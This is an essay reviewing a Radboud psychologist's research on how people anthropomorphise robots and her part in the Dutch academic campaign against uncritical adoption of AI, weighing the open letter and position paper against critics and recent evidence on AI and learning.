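*Mind-Reading Machines* (Grundke, Stein and Appel, 2022) reviews research on how people react to machines that can feel and machines that can think. Gray and Wegner found in 2012 that people rated machines with experience, the ability to feel, as more unsettling than machines with agency, the ability to think and act. Appel and colleagues later found the same order, and a robot that was only a tool was rated the least eerie. Another team found something similar with smart speakers. One likely reason is that people regard feeling as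 more fundamental to being human.

The order reverses when a robot detects thoughts or emotions in people instead of having them itself. In two experiments with 335 and 536 participants, Grundke and colleagues described a robot that could detect either its user's thoughts or emotions. Participants found the robot that detected thoughts eerier. People are used to others noticing their moods, but they expect their thoughts to stay private.

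Müller and colleagues had speculated that a robot with feelings might be more relatable than one that carries out complex thought and feels nothing. But the experiments on machines with minds of their own suggest that a robot with feelings is the eerier of the two. In the 2019 dilemmas, however, feelings were what protected the robot. People can find a machine creepy and still think it wrong to hurt it, and the newer studies of robot abuse from 2025 and 2026 deal mainly with the second reaction. None of these studies establishes how the two reactions combine when someone has to live with the machine.

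### Children and older adults

The 182 students who rated the pictures were aged 17 to 24, and 153 of them were women. Müller and colleagues suggested that older people, who may have seen fewer robots, could feel more threatened. They did not test this, but Müller had already studied how people of other ages humanise machines.

In *You, robot?* (2021), Nijssen, Müller and colleagues examined how attributing emotions to a robot affects children's willingness to share with it. Nijssen told IO+ that children shared their stickers more readily when they thought a robot was behaving like a human, whatever it looked like. Looks mattered more to adults. Sharing a sticker requires a small but real sacrifice from the child, unlike answering a written dilemma.

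Nijssen, Pletti and colleagues (2021), in *Does agency matter?*, recorded the brain activity of 4- and 8-year-olds as they watched robots and humans perform actions, and found a difference between the two age groups. They measured the mu rhythm, which usually weakens both when people move and when they watch someone else move. Researchers call this response to another's movement motor resonance. The team expected motor resonance to depend on whether the actor seemed to move of its own will.

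The 8-year-olds responded more strongly to a non-agentic robot than to an agentic one, even though the movements were the same. The 4-year-olds showed no such difference. Nijssen and colleagues discuss the result in terms of predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts what it will perceive and reacts to errors. Older children might find it harder to predict the movements of something that isn't supposed to act by itself. A stronger brain response to a movement evidently doesn't have to mean that a child sees more of a mind behind it. This complicates any simple link with the joint-task experiments, in which people were generally more likely to co-represent a partner's actions when they believed the partner acted intentionally.

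In *How (not) to increase older adults' tendency to anthropomorphise in serious games*, Müller, Chen and colleagues (2018) tested whether a humanising story has a lasting effect on older adults. They first asked 57 people aged 65 to 88 to read about "Einstein", a digital character in a brain-training app. One version, about 200 words long, described him as having emotions and agency, while the other described him as merely programmed. Everyone saw the same picture. Readers of the first version rated his mind as more human-like (5.36 against 3.29 on a seven-point scale) and identified with him more, but did not feel significantly closer to him.

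In a second study, 42 people aged 50 to 82 read one of the same stories and then had the app on their own phones or tablets for three weeks. Short reminders after the first and second weeks continued each story's description of Einstein. By the end, the difference had disappeared, with average ratings of 2.43 after the humanising story and 2.71 after the mechanical one. The story made no significant difference to how long people played, how many games they finished or how many points they scored. They used the app for about five minutes a day on average.

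Müller and colleagues think the effect of the story wore off. They can't be sure, because they did not ask this second group for their impressions straight after reading. The story may never have affected them. A Bayesian analysis, which can weigh evidence for the absence of an effect, gave only weak to moderate evidence of no difference after three weeks. If the impression does fade, this also matters for the 2019 dilemmas, because someone who has used a robot every day for three weeks may no longer be thinking about the story that came with it.

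## Her part in the case for critical AI literacy

In 2022 Müller was co-applicant on a grant of about €780,000 for a chatbot to support student well-being. Three years later she was among the academics who called on Dutch universities to stop adopting AI uncritically. She need not have changed her mind in between, since someone can want to develop a chatbot for one purpose and still object when a university gives everyone a commercial one without checking whether it helps them learn.

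### The essay and the open letter

On 12 June 2025, Müller published the essay *Critical AI Literacy: Beyond hegemonic perspectives on sustainability* with Marcela Suarez, Olivia Guest and Iris van Rooij. It appeared in the newsletter of Radboud's centre for sustainability research, a subject Müller had already worked on for years. Suarez teaches critical perspectives on AI at Radboud. Guest and van Rooij are computational cognitive scientists there, and van Rooij had worked with Müller on the 2021 mouse-tracking study.

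Suarez lectured on related themes a year later. Radboud University's announcement of her lecture, *Against the uncritical adoption of AI technologies in education* (2026), lists demand for energy, water and land among AI's harms. It also describes a less familiar concern, that sustainability frameworks such as the UN's development goals can themselves reproduce inequality between rich and poor countries.

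Two weeks after the essay came a letter to the boards of all Dutch universities and universities of applied sciences. Müller was fifth among the 31 academics listed under Guest, van Rooij, Suarez Estrada and colleagues' *Open Letter: Stop the Uncritical Adoption of AI Technologies in Academia* (2025). They asked universities to reconsider their direct financial ties to AI companies, and made five demands:

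- Resist the introduction of AI into university software, whether it comes from Microsoft, OpenAI or Apple.
- Ban AI for student assignments, as universities already ban essay mills.
- Stop normalising the hype about what AI can do.
- Protect the freedom of staff to apply these principles in their teaching and research, and on the computers they have to use.
- Sustain critical thinking about AI, without conflicts of interest from industry funding.

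The signatories supported the ban by arguing that academic training exists to teach people to handle problems nobody has solved before, not to solve problems quickly. A student who submits a chatbot's essay misses the practice the assignment was meant to provide. The signatories also said that lecturers should not have to police cheating, though it is hard to see how a university could enforce the ban for take-home work unless somebody did.

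### Teaching people to resist or reclaim AI

The same group of Radboud researchers runs a project on critical AI literacy. According to Radboud University's *Critical AI Literacy (CAIL)*, the project aims to help students, academics and professionals find ways of "resisting or reclaiming AI" in their own work. Courses at the university's School of Artificial Intelligence cover the history and foundations of AI as well as its psychological, social and environmental harms. The team is also developing materials for schoolchildren, teachers and school board members.

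Advocates of critical AI literacy define those harms broadly. *Resources*, a reading list from Critical AI Literacy that includes the June essay, covers the water that data centres consume, bias in the ranking of job applicants and the Dutch government's use of algorithms in its welfare system.

On her Radboud University profile, Müller says she studies how to teach people about the dangers of AI so that they can make "value-driven choices about their AI use". She also gives workshops for outside organisations. Unlike the letter's ban on AI in assignments, her wording allows for people choosing to use AI. But to make that choice, people also need to know about AI's benefits, which a course that covers only dangers would leave out.

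Radboud University's *The CAIL research project in the media* (2025) lists one item under Müller's name, the 6 August 2025 edition of the television news programme *Nieuwsuur*, but does not identify who spoke.

The term "critical AI literacy" is older than the Radboud project, and some educators use it to mean something more favourable to AI. *Assistant, Parrot, or Colonizing Loudspeaker?* (2024) takes the term from a 2023 text by Maha Bali and connects it with Stuart Selber's earlier work on computers. Selber distinguished functional literacy, knowing how to operate a tool, from critical literacy, knowing how to question it. He thought students needed both to use and build technology in an informed way.

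*The Mechanical Yes-Man* (2025) takes a stronger version of this view. It argues that teachers can't guide students through critical AI literacy without engaging directly with the tools, and that teachers who retreat from AI "out of fear or principle" abandon their students to it. This is partly right. People can learn a lot about a chatbot's owners, training data and energy use without using it, but they need to examine real answers to recognise where those answers go wrong. A course can provide examples without letting students use the chatbot for their assignments, so the argument is a better objection to ignorance of AI than to the ban.

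### The position paper

The group makes its fullest case in a position paper by Guest, Suarez and colleagues, *Against the Uncritical Adoption of 'AI' Technologies in Academia*. They released it as a preprint in September 2025, and *Digital Culture & Education* published a journal version in 2026. Müller is listed third of 18 authors, but the author order does not show which parts she wrote, so the arguments are best attributed to the whole group.

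Guest and colleagues start with vocabulary. They reject phrases like "generative AI" because they believe these are designed to dazzle people and avoid scrutiny. In statistics, for example, a generative model describes how data could have arisen, so that it can produce new examples. Some very simple and old models do this. In advertising, the same word suggests creativity and covers products that write text, draw pictures or compose music. A university debating whether to allow "generative AI" may therefore have no particular product in mind, which makes it hard to ask whether the product works.

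This is a good argument for naming the product, but a vague name is not evidence that the product is useless. The letter's signatories also use "AI" in their demands, because they need a word for what they want to keep out.

Guest and colleagues then ask readers to refuse several ways of framing the debate, including the claim that universities must embrace an AI future because it is coming anyway. The researchers call this a marketing frame in *Opposing the inevitability of AI at universities is possible and necessary*, Radboud University's announcement of the preprint. Such a prediction can help make itself true. If every university buys chatbots because it expects the others to, they will all have chatbots, even if none would have chosen them on their merits.

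They also deny that the present excitement about AI is unique. *70 years of AI hype* (2025) collects some of the historical quotations in the paper. The oldest is from 1955, when John McCarthy and colleagues proposed that ten people spend two months finding out how to make machines use language and improve themselves, and expected significant progress in that time. Thirty years later, Tom Athanasiou complained that the culture of AI "thrives on exaggeration and refuses to examine its own failures".

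The history gives good reason to distrust deadlines, but less reason to distrust the goals, since a forecast can be decades too early and still turn out to be right. Machines now use language and solve problems that McCarthy's group would have reserved for humans.

Anthropomorphism is the frame closest to Müller's own research. Guest and colleagues argue against both anthropomorphism and circular reasoning in discussions of AI systems. The two easily combine, as when someone says that a chatbot must understand a question because it gives a sensible answer, and then that the answer is sensible because the chatbot understood. Müller's experiments, in which a short story could make people credit a machine with more of a mind, help explain why such reasoning is tempting. The experiments measured people's beliefs, so they can't show whether any particular machine has a mind.

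Finally, the paper rejects the ideas that all students now cheat and that all students need AI. Universities that believe these ideas have a reason to buy cheating-detection software or a chatbot for every student. The evidence supports neither idea. *The Mechanical Yes-Man* cites a 2024 survey in which 86 per cent of students said they used AI in their studies, but using AI is not the same as cheating with it, and the remaining students evidently managed without it.

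The letter and the paper repeatedly compare AI with tobacco. Guest says that the tobacco industry used university research it had subsidised to claim that its products were healthy, and she fears that AI companies will gain credibility in the same way. At the end of the preprint, its authors say that people can choose not to use AI, just as individuals quit smoking, and also demand regulation of the industry.

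The comparison is reasonable as a warning about corporate influence, but less so as an argument about use. A cigarette harms the smoker however she smokes it, while a chatbot's effect on a student may depend a great deal on how the student uses it.

### Does careful use make a difference?

The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack makes roughly this objection in *Against the "Against"*, a post on his blog Replication Index that he says he wrote with ChatGPT's help. He agrees that uncritical adoption is dangerous but thinks that Guest and colleagues treat all use of AI as uncritical. He gives four examples of better use. Students can question a chatbot about statistical models and their assumptions, practise comparing theories with it, or have it explain a difficult text before they return to the original. Researchers who, like him, are not native speakers of English can use it to polish their writing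 so that reviewers judge their ideas instead of their fluency.

The paper sets conditions for acceptable use of AI, so it does not rule out every use. It applies five principles of research integrity to AI: honesty, scrupulousness, transparency, independence and responsibility. Honesty requires researchers to disclose their use of AI. Scrupulousness requires them to use only products that are well specified and validated for the scientific task in question. Transparency requires open-source software whose results others can reproduce.

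But they are mostly conditions on the product, whereas Schimmack's distinction concerns the user. However carefully a researcher questions a closed commercial chatbot, she can't make its workings open or its output reproducible. This is a strong reply if she uses the chatbot to analyse data, but a weak one if she uses it to correct her English, because readers can judge the corrected sentences and nobody needs to reproduce the correction. The reply also doesn't help defend the letter's ban on AI in assignments, which makes no exception for students who would use it critically.

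Some of Müller's colleagues at Radboud also favour guided use. In *How AI is turning education upside down*, an article in the university magazine Vox, Jan Bransen, academic lead of the Teaching and Learning Centre, argues that students should be able to experiment more with AI. He can imagine them using ChatGPT often, as long as they engage with it critically and understand why they need to learn to write. His colleague Jeroen de Jong suggests that students could learn the theory of academic writing at home and do the writing in class, with a teacher nearby.

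Evi Topali and Karmijn Steekelenburg, of the National Education Lab AI, oppose banning AI in secondary schools and want pupils to learn to use it safely. The lab's researchers are developing a tool that lets teachers watch how pupils interact with a chatbot. In another experiment, a teacher can deliberately give the AI wrong answers, so pupils have to check what it tells them.

Sven Braster, a severely dyslexic sociology student and chair of the student council, explains in the same article what would be lost under a strict ban. He uses ChatGPT to check his language, and when revising he summarises its explanations in his own words and asks it whether he has understood them. He also thinks that many other students use it mainly to avoid work. A rule that protects those students could take away a tool that helps him. The letter's signatories do not explain how universities should deal with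 such cases.

cognitivebleed's *"Uncritical AI Adoption" vs. the Gain Equation* likewise recommends "critical adoption", arguing that it is too late to keep AI out of software that everyone uses. But the post also describes a workshop on academic writing where the author spent more than an hour and a half teaching rules for writing clear sentences, then showed participants that chatbots often break those rules. Three of the four teams were still happy to let AI do all the revising. One workshop proves little, but it suggests that warning people about a tool's weaknesses may not be enough to make them use it critically.

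Stephen Downes (2025), a Canadian writer on educational technology, makes a different objection. He doubts that universities adopt anything uncritically, and calls AI the most criticised technology he has seen in his career. He thinks Guest and colleagues should explicitly defend values such as openness and inclusion instead of attacking AI. Dagmar Monett, one of the 18 authors, later published a critical response to another text by Downes, *On machine unintelligence and ethical principles* (2026).

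### Can AI do academic work?

In the university's announcement of the preprint, the researchers say that AI is "not able to produce actual, qualitative academic work". Müller and the other signatories of the open letter similarly wrote that AI models are by construction unconcerned with truth, and that their output is at best "accidentally true".

A mathematical proof from 2026 shows that the general claim is wrong. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's AI model, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*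 (2026).

The same month, a start-up's AI research system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in quantum computing. Scott Aaronson reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it.

A defender of the letter could reply that a language model still has no built-in guarantee of truth, and that the guarantee for the Riemann proof comes from Lean. That is correct, but human mathematicians make mistakes too, and nobody concludes that their theorems are only accidentally true. A better defence would be to narrow the claim, since few academic fields have anything like Lean. A historian who asks a chatbot to summarise an archive has to check the summary against the documents, or she may miss a confidently stated mistake.

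The case for protecting students' learning still holds despite these results, because it doesn't depend on AI being bad at academic work. A better chatbot can even make the problem worse by giving students more reason to skip the practice. Roberto Trotta's argument for restraint in *On the indiscriminate adoption of AI* (2025) doesn't depend on AI's weakness either. He sees much promise in AI but wants to limit its use in research, because he thinks academia exists primarily to advance knowledge for humans. A correct proof that no person understood would fall short of that aim.

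### Industry funding, consent and lost skills

A proof by an AI system has little bearing on the paper's other claims, which need different evidence. Van Rooij says the AI industry funds much of the academic research on AI, which risks distorting its findings. The tobacco precedent makes such distortion plausible, but showing that it has happened with AI would require comparing industry-funded and independent studies of the same question.

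The danger also depends on the kind of research. An Anthropic employee produced the Riemann proof with the company's own AI, but this hardly matters because people outside the company have checked the proof. It would matter much more if an AI company paid for a study of whether its chatbot helps students learn, since the company could influence which students the researchers tested, what they measured and whether they published a disappointing result.

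The complaint about consent is that universities introduced AI without asking the people who have to work with it. Leiden University's *Against the Uncritical Adoption of 'AI' Technologies in Academia* (2026), which announces a seminar by co-author Andrea Reyes Elizondo, gives the example of software updates that arrive with chatbots included. It says that academics, students and support staff have had no say. (Müller's seat on Radboud's Works Council gives her one formal way to raise such matters.)

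*Resisting Enchantment and Determinism* (2026) offers some evidence of how universities present these decisions. It analyses about forty sets of university guidelines on AI, mostly European, and picks out more than 30 passages to illustrate the assumptions and rhetoric in them. The passages show that such rhetoric exists, but not how common it is. Guidelines also can't show whether a university consulted its staff before it bought the software. A board can buy a product that half its professors have criticised, so Downes's point that academics criticise AI constantly may be right but doesn't answer the complaint.

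Van Rooij and Guest go further and say that most students and staff do not want this kind of adoption, and that large numbers of students would favour a ban. The high rate of use in the 2024 survey does not necessarily contradict them. A student may use a chatbot only because she thinks her classmates do, and would be relieved if nobody could. To find out how many students are in that position, researchers would have to ask about both use and preferences.

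Guest worries that students who learn through automation won't know what to do when something breaks. Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar problem in industry in her 1983 article *Ironies of automation*, which the letter lists among its resources. When a machine does the routine work, its operators lose practice, yet they still have to take over when it fails.

For students, the evidence is newer and less settled. Sina Rismanchian and colleagues analysed 3.2 million interactions with an online learning program over ten years, as Carl Hendrick reports in *The Death of the University Degree*. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, college students spent about 27 per cent less time on word problems that AI could easily solve, and high school students spent about 31 per cent less. Less time does not by itself mean less learning, since a good explanation also saves time, but the researchers concluded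 in their preprint, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, that learning had suffered too.

De Jong, who has followed the research for Radboud's Teaching and Learning Centre, describes the early results on critical thinking as mixed. On a visit to the University of Gothenburg, Bransen heard of students who asked a chatbot for several versions of an argument and then judged which was strongest. This is an anecdote set against a very large dataset, and the students may not be typical. But judging arguments is a different activity from having a chatbot solve a word problem, so both findings could be true. The letter's unqualified claim that AI use "has been shown to hinder learning" is therefore too broad. Still, the evidence that students often use AI in ways that hinder learning is strong enough to justify keeping some assignments free of it.
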